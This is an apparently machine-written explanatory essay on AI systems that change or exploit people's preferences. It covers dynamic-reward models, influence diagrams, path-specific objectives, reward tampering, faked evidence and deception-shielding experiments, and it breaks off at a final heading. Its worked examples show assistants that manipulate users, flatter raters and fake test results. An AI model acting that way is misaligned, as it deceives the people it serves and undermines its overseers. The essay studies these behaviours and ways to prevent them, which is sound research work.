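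### A model in which preferences change

Micah Carroll and colleagues take a different approach in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which puts changes in the person directly into the model. Their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, consists of:

- a set S of states and a set A of actions for the assistant;
- a set Θ of reward parameters that the person might have;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state together with the next reward parameter;
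- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

The assistant's action can now change θ as well as the state of the world. The model assumes the assistant knows all the reward functions and how they change, so the difficulties that arise are not caused by a lack of information about the person.

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. Bob's usual self assigns −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to being left alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone. Bob starts as his usual self, and the table gives totals over three steps.

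| Policy | Judged at each step by Bob as he is then | Judged throughout by his usual self | Judged throughout by the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show them | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two selves want opposite things from the assistant.

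The first column shows why an assistant might want to change Bob's preferences. Over one step, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10, but each later step earns 90 more than doing nothing. The totals are 0 and 20 over two steps, and 100 and 30 over three, so changing Bob's preferences earns more over three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues define the assistant's influence on Bob by comparison with an inaction baseline, which is how his reward parameter would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. A policy influences him if it gives the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … a different probability distribution than inaction would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences him. These definitions count accidental side effects as influence, as well as keeping Bob the same when he would otherwise have changed.

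The baseline is often hard to specify. A recommender system has to recommend something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues choose ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The numbers in Bob's example also don't determine which of his selves should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does once she has exercised. They model her case with the same states, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's usual self and Diana's energetic one, but no formula based only on these states, transitions and rewards can do both.

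One could instead include the person's state of mind in the state of the world and use a single fixed reward function, much as Armstrong's heroin reward does. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of weighing a person's changing preferences can be rewritten as a fixed reward if the state includes the history so far. But the designer still has to decide how to weigh the preferences before writing the fixed reward.

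### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice and test them on Bob, Diana, a clickbait example and Derek, a reluctant poet in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it and value each step of that life at −10.

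| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | Influence it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | hers at that step | changes that make her easier to please | turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | hers at the end | anything that leaves her approving in retrospect | changes Bob even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | hers at the start | whatever serves her first wishes, including stopping her from changing | makes Derek a miserable poet |
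| Natural shifts | those she would have had at that step under inaction | whatever serves those | still makes Derek a poet, and can't help her improve on her natural development |
| Constrained real-time | hers at that step, with every policy that affects their development ruled out | none | often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | hers now, counting only the next step | whatever pays off at once | rewards clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
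| Privileged reward | one set that the designer picks | whatever serves that set | somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | every set she could come to have | only influence that is acceptable under all of them | may leave only inaction, as with Bob |

Derek's case shows that an assistant can't avoid changing people by ignoring their later preferences. The initial-reward objective scores outcomes by his early ambition, and the only way to fulfil that ambition is to put him in a situation where he loses it. The assistant gains nothing from the change, but it has no reason to prevent it. The same objective can also make the assistant keep people as they are. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to change him back if he recovers by chance.

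Some of these objectives resemble those companies already use to train AI systems, though Carroll and colleagues note that the match depends on simplifications. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state when she clicks. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is close to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. This can reward flattery, since only the rater's opinion after being flattered counts.

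A defender of the real-time objective could reply that Bob's numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, his usual self should value it at far below −100, and lower still when more steps lie ahead. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers, and the two selves could keep adjusting theirs forever. The objective also assumes that the rewards of a person's different selves are on one scale, which is disputed. Their argument shows that adjusting the numbers can't prove the real-time objective right about Bob, though it doesn't prove the objective wrong.

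The last objective in the table combines two conditions. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π judged throughout by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better under some θ and at least as good under all the rest. This objective permits influence, and Carroll and colleagues think it should, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change.

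For Bob, only inaction passes, because his usual self loses 110 whenever the assistant shows him a conspiracy theory. Diana's numbers are the same, so her trainer can't nudge her either. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation. Where no action passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

### Planning further ahead

A common proposal is to stop an assistant from influencing people by making it short-sighted. Over one or two steps, changing Bob's preferences isn't worthwhile under the real-time objective. But a short horizon can also create incentives that a longer one would remove. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines raise a user's reward at first and then make her distrust the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the later loss. According to Carroll and colleagues,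 this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a ten-step manipulation from five-step episodes. It also leaves more time for gains to make up for an early loss, and it exposes harms that only appear later.

Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible reward parameters and an assistant that can irreversibly change her from one to the other. They prove that if her long-run average reward per step can be higher after the change than the best average available without it, the real-time objective will lead the assistant to change her once its horizon is long enough. This happens because any one-time loss of reward from making the change becomes negligible when spread over enough steps. The proof covers only deterministic cases with a finite number of states, but the reasoning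 is simple and probably applies more widely.

The effects can also conflict. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Steps the assistant plans for | Total if it does nothing | Total if it influences her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
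| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer with a ten-step system could remove the incentive to influence by shortening the horizon to five steps or lengthening it to sixteen. She would have to know this range, and an assistant that can influence someone in many ways has a different range for each way.

### Beliefs inside θ

The dynamic-reward model doesn't by itself distinguish altering a person's terminal preferences from informing her. Carroll and colleagues define θ as her "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she judges the assistant's actions, such as preferences, beliefs, emotions and hunger. They define it this broadly because current reward-learning methods don't separate these things. They think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but they leave that decision to whoever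 uses the model.

The decision matters in the knee example. The person can have the medical test from the first section and choose based on the result, or the assistant can praise her until she asks for exercise. First let θ contain only terminal preferences, and let Θ contain both her original preferences and those she has after the praise.

| Judged by | Do nothing | Test | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
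| Her original preferences | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Her preferences after the praise | 6 | 7.5 | 7 |

The test is unambiguously desirable and the praise isn't, which is the result most people would want. The result changes if θ includes her belief about her knee and she rates each treatment by its expected worth at that belief. Before the test she values exercise at 5 and surgery at 6. The test leads to each treatment half the time, so by her original belief the policy is worth 5.5, which is less than the 6 from doing nothing. The criterion now rejects the test, although the test would help her, because it rejects any policy that is worse than doing nothing by her uninformed judgement.

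Carroll and colleagues suggest judging outcomes by correct beliefs instead of the person's own, so that an assistant can't gain by misleading her. That would restore the right answer here, but the assistant would have to know which parts of her judgement are beliefs, which they expect to be very difficult in practice.

### A robot that changed people's goals

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that changed simulated people's goals, though the robots had not been told to do so. A person and a robot controlled a robot arm together, and each movement was an equal mix of their commands. The robot planned with a model of how people learn, which was trained on 50 demonstrations.

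In one task, a simulated person wanted to put an object in one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. In another, she wanted to reach for a cup in a straight line, though the robot knew that approaching from above was less likely to fail. The robot received a reward for completing the task in the way it knew would work and for interfering as little as possible, but not for changing her mind.

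The robot pushed hard at first, until her goal or preferred movement matched its own, and then needed to help less, which reduced the total effort. A robot that assumed people never change didn't push hard enough to change her, and after repeated conflict it stopped pushing and carried out her commands. The change in her goal was therefore a by-product of planning with a model of how she learns, as it is in Bob's case.

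These results depend on how the researchers simulated people. One kind of simulated person adjusted her goal towards whatever best explained the arm's movements, including the robot's contribution. Real people may notice that a robot is pushing them and resist. Tian and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew best, and they note that one could treat the person's reward as fixed and only her subgoals as changing. That description seems to fit the tray task better. She presumably wanted the object in a tray with room for it, so her preference for a particular tray was instrumental, and telling her which tray was empty would have had the same effect. The robot instead changed her instrumental preference by moving her hand, and Tian and colleagues expect that many robots won't represent the difference between a goal and a subgoal.

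An experiment with ten real people tested a different kind of learning. They steered a robot arm that drifted to one side, and the robot either left them to get used to the drift or taught them by exaggerating it at first. With the teaching, their movements were significantly closer to the best ones (p = 0.001), but in a survey they didn't report learning more or understanding the arm better. Each session lasted only about a minute, which may have been too short for them to notice. The robot taught them a fact about the arm, so the study doesn't show that a robot can change what real people value, but it does show that a robot can change how people act without their noticing the improvement.

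## Separating belief and preference effects in an influence diagram

The dynamic-reward model can represent a medical test and a month of praise in the same way, as a move from one cognitive state to another. An influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows for what affects what, so it can show whether an act changes a person's request through her beliefs or through her preferences. By deleting some arrows when scoring the assistant's acts, a designer can try to reward it for informing someone without rewarding it for altering her terminal preferences.

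### Reading the diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw an agent's decisions as squares, its payoffs as diamonds and everything else as circles. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can causally affect another. An arrow into a square is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides, and the agent can base its decision only on that information. The arrows never form a loop. Each circle and diamond has a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows into it, and the agent chooses a decision rule for each square.

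The knee example needs one square, one diamond and six circles.

| Node | Shape | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's act | square | nothing |
| The state of her knee | circle | nothing |
| What she observes | circle | the act, the knee |
| Her belief | circle | what she observes |
| Her terminal preferences | circle | the act |
| Her request | circle | her belief, her preferences |
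| The outcome | circle | her request, the knee |
| The reward | diamond | the outcome, her preferences |

The assistant's act can affect her request by two routes. The test acts through the belief route, which runs through her observations and then her beliefs. The praise acts through the preference route, which runs directly to her preferences. Her preferences also have an arrow to the reward, because they determine how good the outcome is.

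Her request is her own decision, but this diagram has only one decision-maker, so it represents the request as a circle whose fixed rule is that she asks for whichever treatment has the higher expected utility. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the diagrams to several decision-makers and includes the assistance game as an example. The incentive results below cover one agent making one decision.

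### Which arrows create an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have a reason to use a variable X as a means. Let X_d be the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen act d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U, with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

The agent's payoff would be different if X responded to d while everything else responded to its actual act.

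Suppose the assistant can praise her, arrange the 70/30 test or do nothing, and its reward uses the preferences she ends up with. Praise earns 7, the test 6.5 and doing nothing 6, so it praises her. If we replace only her preferences with those she would have had if it had done nothing, she asks for surgery and the reward falls to 6. The assistant therefore has a control incentive on her preferences. If we instead replace only her belief with the one the test would have given her, the reward rises to 7.5, because a good result makes exercise worth 9 to someone who has come to enjoy it, and after a bad one she has surgery, worth 6. The assistant therefore has a control incentive on her belief too.

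Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that one can tell without any numbers where such incentives are possible. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a payoff. Even with such a chain, there may be no incentive, because the numbers may make the chain irrelevant. The diagram also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

The standard assistance game has no arrow from the assistant's act to the person's preferences, so no causal path runs from the act through them. The assistant would still get more reward if her preferences were easier to satisfy, but it can't change them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey et al., 2020) introduced control incentives because an earlier definition had counted events that the agent couldn't feasibly cause.

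Real people can be influenced, so a designer can't remove the effect that the arrow represents, but she can delete the arrow from the calculation that scores the assistant. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It has a control incentive on the user's opinions because some opinions make clicks more likely. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user. The model has to predict the user's response to each post on its own, or the score would again include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

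### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The designer picks a default act ā and scores every other act as if the delicate part were as it would have been under ā. If her preferences P are the delicate part, then

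score(a) = E[U, with act a and with P set to P_ā].

In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will still be there whatever the agent does, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

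In the knee example, let the default be to do nothing. The test scores 6.5, as before, because it works through her belief. The score for praise depends on which arrows the designer cuts. If her original preferences are used only to judge the outcome, the praise still changes her request to exercise, which is worth 5 by those preferences. The natural-shifts objective also scores acts this way. Farquhar and colleagues' formula holds her preferences fixed everywhere, including where they affect her request, so it scores praise as if she would still ask for surgery. Praise then scores 6, the same as doing nothing.

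| What the assistant does | Scored by the preferences she ends with | Original preferences judge the outcome | Original preferences held fixed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Arranges the test | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Praises her | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Praises her, knowing that her knee can heal | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The third column penalises the praise but leaves open the chain from the act through her preferences to her request and then to the outcome. In the last row, the assistant has seen a scan that shows the knee can heal, and it can only praise her or do nothing. Praise scores 10 and doing nothing scores 6, so the assistant alters her preferences for her own good. She gets the better treatment, but for a reason unrelated to her knee. The fourth column removes this incentive to alter her preferences.

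### Influence without an incentive

Holding her preferences fixed everywhere has a different weakness. The assistant doesn't try to change them, but it may still do so as a side effect. Suppose she also enjoys being praised, which is worth 0.1 to her whichever treatment she has, and the assistant can again only praise her or do nothing. Praise now scores 6.1 against 6, so the assistant praises her. She comes to value exercise, asks for it, and gets 5.1 by her original preferences. The other version of the score would have given praise 5.1, so the assistant would have done nothing.

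Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that acts not aimed at it rarely do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they have no way to prove it.

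Their own simulation of a recommender system isn't stable. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Good recommendations also make users more active, which the researchers considered acceptable. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. With ordinary scoring, this favours recommenders that make users' tastes more predictable. When the researchers instead scored recommenders by the clicks they would have got had they not changed anyone's tastes, tastes drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on activity. Tastes still drifted because even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more by showing people the same topics repeatedly.

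*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* takes this result as a reason to count side effects as influence. In its example, an agent is rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible. The agent has no control incentive on anyone's preferences, but if random behaviour happens to change them, every optimal policy changes them.

A designer could also penalise preference change itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' preferences, and to penalise shifts that depart from those the designer considers safe. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the safe shifts. The designer still has to decide which shifts are safe, and the method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices.

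### Which preferences she would have had

Both versions of the score depend on an estimate of what the person would have valued under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make it. The most principled is to simulate how her preferences would change under a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how preferences usually develop. The simplest is to assume her preferences stay as they are now. In the recommender simulation, the first method used a default policy that chose articles at random, and it did only marginally better than the other two. Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on the assistant's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

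An assistant's assumption about how a person's preferences will change can alter its decision. Suppose it has to book a patient either a surgeon or a physiotherapist a month ahead, and by then the patient's sister will have talked her into enjoying exercise, whatever the assistant does. If the assistant assumes that the patient's preferences will stay as they are, it books the surgeon, worth 6. If it simulates the month without its influence, it books the physiotherapist, worth 7 to the person she will be. Simulation serves her better here, but the assistant has to know about the sister.

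All three estimates start from her preferences at the moment of the decision. If the assistant changed them by accident last week, this week's baseline includes the change. The agent in the ice cream example behaves the same way when someone is already in the river. This makes sense for a person who no longer wants her assistant to serve her old wishes. But a series of accidental changes, each too small to notice, could add up to a large change that the method would never measure.

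### Lies on the belief route

So far the reward has depended on what happens to her knee. When a system learns from ratings, the reward depends on her own report instead, so her belief has a direct arrow to the reward. Suppose the assistant's reward is the value she reports for her treatment when she chooses it. An honest test earns 6.5 on average, since she reports 7 after a good result and 6 after a bad one. A faked good result always earns 7. Faking the result doesn't change her preferences, so holding them fixed makes no difference to these rewards, even though she has lost 1 by her own standards.

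Everitt, Hutter and colleagues found the same two problems in agents that interfere with their own reward. An agent can change the reward function or corrupt the information the function receives. In their running example, an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, it can reset the values its program gives to rocks and diamonds. In the other, it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Changing the values resembles altering a person's preferences, and putting pictures in front of the camera resembles deceiving them.

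One of their solutions to faked input bases the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped pictures to its camera knows that they aren't diamonds, and it needs accurate beliefs to plan. In the knee example, the assistant would score her request by its own estimate of her knee. After a faked result, that estimate is still 0.5, so exercise scores 5 and the assistant gains nothing by faking the result.

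This works only if the reward function can read the assistant's beliefs correctly. For trained models, that is an open research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises with the same kind of diagram. The solution also doesn't prevent every lie. If the assistant knows from a scan that her knee can heal, but she wouldn't believe the assistant if it told her, faking a test result gets her the better treatment and scores 10.

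Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also analyse assistance games, and show that the agent's only reason to influence the person's messages is to make them more informative. This can still be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate her. The result also relies on the diagram leaving out some arrows. Her messages must affect the world only through the agent's actions, the reward must not depend on them, and they must carry no information about how the world works.

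The knee example breaks the first condition. Her request is evidence about what she values, but it also decides which treatment she gets, because the assistant arranges whatever she asks for. The assistant therefore has a reason to steer her request. It would not have that reason if it chose the treatment and used her request only as evidence, but then she would lose the final say over her treatment.

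### Telling belief from preference

The method assumes that the designer can draw belief and preference as separate nodes and estimate each. If the designer draws a single node for the person's state of mind and holds it fixed, the calculation leaves out what the person would learn from the test. The test then scores 6, the same as doing nothing, so the assistant has no reason to inform the person.

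Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) ran into this problem in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In the first, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. An attacker sees whether the defender stands firm or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak one. The defender earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for standing firm if strong or retreating if weak. A defender that always stands firm is never attacked and earns 2.9 on average, while one that honestly acts according to its type earns 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the defender's act to the attacker's decision during training, and the defender learned the honest policy.

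In the second game, one player knows which of three numbers is correct and the other has to bet on one. The first player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Its act affects its payoff only through what the other player does. With the arrow removed, the first player has no reason to choose one act over another and learns nothing, so the other player has to guess. Sahbane and colleagues point out that removing all influence on another person also removes teaching and honest persuasion.

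They propose a check called shielding, which leaves the arrow in place. The agent keeps a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better-scoring one only if the new one isn't deceptive. A policy is deceptive if the agent intentionally causes the other player's decision and that player has a false belief the agent doesn't share. In both games, shielding found the best honest policy. But the program tested every possible situation, which is practical only in tiny games, and it needed an honest policy to start from. Because the check concerns false beliefs, it wouldn't flag the praise in the knee example.

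Another approach divides the diagram by time instead of labelling its nodes. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which each action earns the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that action, and nothing from later steps. Using the graph test, it shows that such an agent has control incentives only on the present state and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has them on later ones. An assistant trained like this has no reason to change someone's tastes now to please her more easily next month. Like any short-sighted assistant, it can still gain from influence that works immediately, such as flattering the overseer.

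Even with separate nodes for beliefs and preferences, someone has to decide which nodes are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision and suggest political beliefs as a possible example. A designer who treats some beliefs as delicate would hold them fixed along with preferences, and would have to specify which facts an assistant may teach. The designer also has to observe or infer what people believe, which Farquhar and colleagues say can be hard.

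### From belief to preferences

The diagram of the knee example leaves out an arrow from belief to preferences, which probably exists in real people, since news can change what someone cares about. Adding the arrow creates a third route, in which informing the person alters her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram removes this route along with the direct route from act to preferences, because it removes every arrow into the delicate part from the agent's acts and from the rest of the world. In the knee example, the test would still score 6.5 for the better choice it allows, but any change it made to what she values, good or bad, would not affect the score.

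The third route also makes the score harder to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that an experiment can't isolate an act's effect along some routes if the act affects a variable that then influences the result both along a route that counts and along one that doesn't. With the new arrow, belief is such a variable. To measure the effect through belief alone, an experimenter would need the same woman to hold two beliefs at once, with her request shaped by the one she has after the test and her preferences by the one she would have had without it. A programmer can do this in a simulation by setting both beliefs directly. Estimating the effect in a real person requires further assumptions about how her mind works.

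## Why choices cannot fully separate beliefs from values

A designer who represents a person's beliefs and values as separate nodes has to find out both, and the natural evidence is her choices. But many different combinations of beliefs and values could explain those choices, even if the designer could see every choice she would make and knew that she never made a mistake.

### The identification problem

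Suppose a person ranks acts by their expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u_s(a), summed over the possible states s,

where p(s) is the probability she gives to state s and u_s(a) is what act a is worth to her in that state. The subscript allows for state-dependent utility, which means that the scale or ranking of her utilities can vary with the state. An extra thousand pounds, for example, may be worth less to someone who is stuck in hospital than to someone who can travel.

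Now take any other probabilities q that are positive for the same states, and rescale her utilities state by state:

v_s(a) = [p(s) / q(s)] · u_s(a).

Then for every act,

Σ q(s) · v_s(a) = Σ q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · u_s(a) = Σ p(s) · u_s(a).

Someone with beliefs q and utilities v therefore makes the same choices as someone with beliefs p and utilities u. An observer can explain her choices with almost any beliefs by adjusting her utilities to fit. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls this the identification problem. The proof assumes that her acts don't affect which state is true. This ambiguity differs from the one in reward shaping, which changes rewards but not beliefs.

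### Bets on the knee

After a good test result, the person with the bad knee puts the chance that it can heal at 0.7 and keeps her original values. An observer can explain her choices with a belief of 0.5 by multiplying the value of each option by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 if the knee can heal and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if it can't. Exercise is then worth 14 if the knee can heal and 0 if it can't, which averages 7. Surgery is worth 8.4 or 3.6, which averages 6.

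A person with these rescaled values has learned nothing about her knee. She now cares more about every outcome in which it can heal and less about every outcome in which it can't. An assistant might cause this change by talking constantly about the life she will have once she is running again, until any other future seems hardly worth planning for.

Suppose a scan next year will show whether her knee could have healed, and she can buy betting tickets on the result. Each winning ticket pays a small prize that was originally worth 1 to her whether or not the knee could have healed.

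| | After the test | Rescaled values | After the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the knee can heal | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worth of exercise if it can / cannot | 10 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 12 / 2 |
| Worth of surgery if it can / cannot | 6 / 6 | 8.4 / 3.6 | 6 / 6 |
| Expected utility of exercise / surgery | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| Ticket that pays if it can heal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Ticket that pays if it can't | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
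| Exercise minus surgery, by her original preferences | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The tickets show that the praise from the first section changed her values. It added 2 to the value of exercise and left the value of the prize unchanged, so she values both tickets equally. Someone who had only become better informed would pay more than twice as much for the ticket on healing. But the rescaled values produce the same ticket prices as the test does, and no other bet could tell the two apart, because the proof covers every act, including bets.

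Watching how she responds to further evidence doesn't help either. Suppose she takes another 70/30 test and it comes out well. If she believed 0.7 before, the values of the two tickets are now in the ratio 0.49 to 0.09. If she believed 0.5 and had rescaled values of 1.4 and 0.6, her belief rises to 0.7 and the tickets are worth 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is the same ratio.

Either explanation is enough to predict her choices, but an assistant needs the right one to know whether it helped her, because by her original preferences she gained 1 in one case and lost 1 in the other. Some economists treat a person's probabilities as only parameters in a summary of her choices, and on that view there is no further fact about her belief to get wrong. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues against treating all such summaries as equivalent, since two of them can determine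 the same preferences but describe different states of mind.

### Insurance, an operation and two currencies

Tsakas's main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it loses her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think his probability of recovery is 0.9.

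But she loves him, and she would get more out of money if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference means that she puts the probability of his recovery at 0.1. Nor would it help to use a quadratic scoring rule, a common way for economists to measure beliefs, which pays a person less the further her stated probability is from what happens. Those payments would also be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, so with a real belief of 0.1 she does best to report 0.9.

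The example descends from one that the economist Robert Aumann put to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through four versions of it. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, and a decision theorist tries to find it by offering him bets. In three of the versions he puts her chance of survival at one half:

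- If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, he bets like someone who puts her survival at two thirds.
- If nothing would matter to him after her death, he bets as though she could not die.
- If her death would make him more cautious, so that a sum x is worth only √x to him, his bets contradict each other. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1 in which she lives (worth 10) than on her death (worth 5). For a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 1.5 is more than 0.9.

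In the fourth version he becomes an ascetic and prefers less money to more, so his bets again make no sense as a guide to probability. Bets can therefore reveal a change in the shape or direction of his utility for money. If her death would only shrink the scale of that utility, his bets are consistent but misleading about his beliefs.

Choices can fail to separate beliefs from values even when no strong feelings are involved. In 1990 the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this with currencies. In a simplified version, a trader is indifferent between a claim to one dollar in state A and a claim to one dollar in state B. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states would conclude that she thinks they are equally likely. But a dollar will buy 100 yen in A and 150 yen in B, so she must also be indifferent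 between 100 yen in A and 150 yen in B. An observer who assumed that a yen is worth the same in both states would conclude that she gives A a probability of 0.6, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. Both observers assume state-independent utility and predict all her trades, but they disagree about her beliefs because one measures value in dollars and the other in yen.

### Rotating probability into value

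So far, the person's acts have been separate from the state of the world. In the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, she ranks events, including her own acts. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value V(E), the average worth of what might happen if E is true. This gives a second way to change her probabilities and values together without changing her preferences. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explained it geometrically, working from an idea of Scott Garrabrant's.

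Let Q(E) = P(E) · V(E), where P(E) is the probability a person assigns to event E and V(E) is the event's value to her. If two events can't both happen, the event that one or the other happens has a P equal to the sum of their P's and a Q equal to the sum of their Q's. Each event can therefore be drawn as an arrow with horizontal part P and vertical part Q, and combining two such events means adding their arrows. An event's value is the slope of its arrow, so she prefers the event whose arrow has the greater slope.

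Rotating all the arrows by the same angle θ doesn't change which is steeper, as long as none of them passes the vertical. For a clockwise turn, the new coordinates are

P′ = P cos θ + Q sin θ and Q′ = Q cos θ − P sin θ.

After scaling the probabilities to add up to 1, one can read the new horizontal parts as beliefs and the new slopes as values. The table shows the result for the knee example after a turn of about 5.7 degrees (tan θ = 0.1), starting from a belief of 0.5 in healing and an equal chance that she chooses either treatment. The equal chance is arbitrary and doesn't affect which treatment she prefers.

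| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, knee can heal | 0.25 | 10 | 0.32 | 4.95 |
| Exercise, knee can't heal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Surgery, knee can heal | 0.25 | 6 | 0.26 | 3.69 |
| Surgery, knee can't heal | 0.25 | 6 | 0.26 | 3.69 |
| Exercise | 0.50 | 5 | 0.48 | 3.27 |
| Surgery | 0.50 | 6 | 0.52 | 3.69 |

She prefers surgery both before and after the rotation. But the probability that her knee can heal is now two thirds if she exercises and one half if she has surgery, so her choosing exercise has become evidence that it can heal. Demski found the same oddity in an example with two paths, where taking the left path became evidence about which world the traveller was in. He regards this as a counterintuitive feature of the framework, not a mistake. A rotation can make acts and states dependent because it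 changes each event's probability according to how good the event is, whereas rescaling multiplies everything in a state by one factor and keeps them independent.

How far the arrows can rotate depends on how extreme her values are, because a probability can't be negative and so no arrow may pass the vertical. Her values here run from 0 to 10. An anticlockwise turn must be less than 5.7 degrees, the point at which successful exercise would have a probability of zero, while a clockwise turn can be almost 90 degrees. If some events were arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, any rotation would take an arrow past the vertical, and only one set of probabilities would fit her preferences. A real person's values seem unlikely to be like that, because if they had no upper limit, there would be some prize for which she would accept an almost certain disaster.

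### When she may be making a mistake

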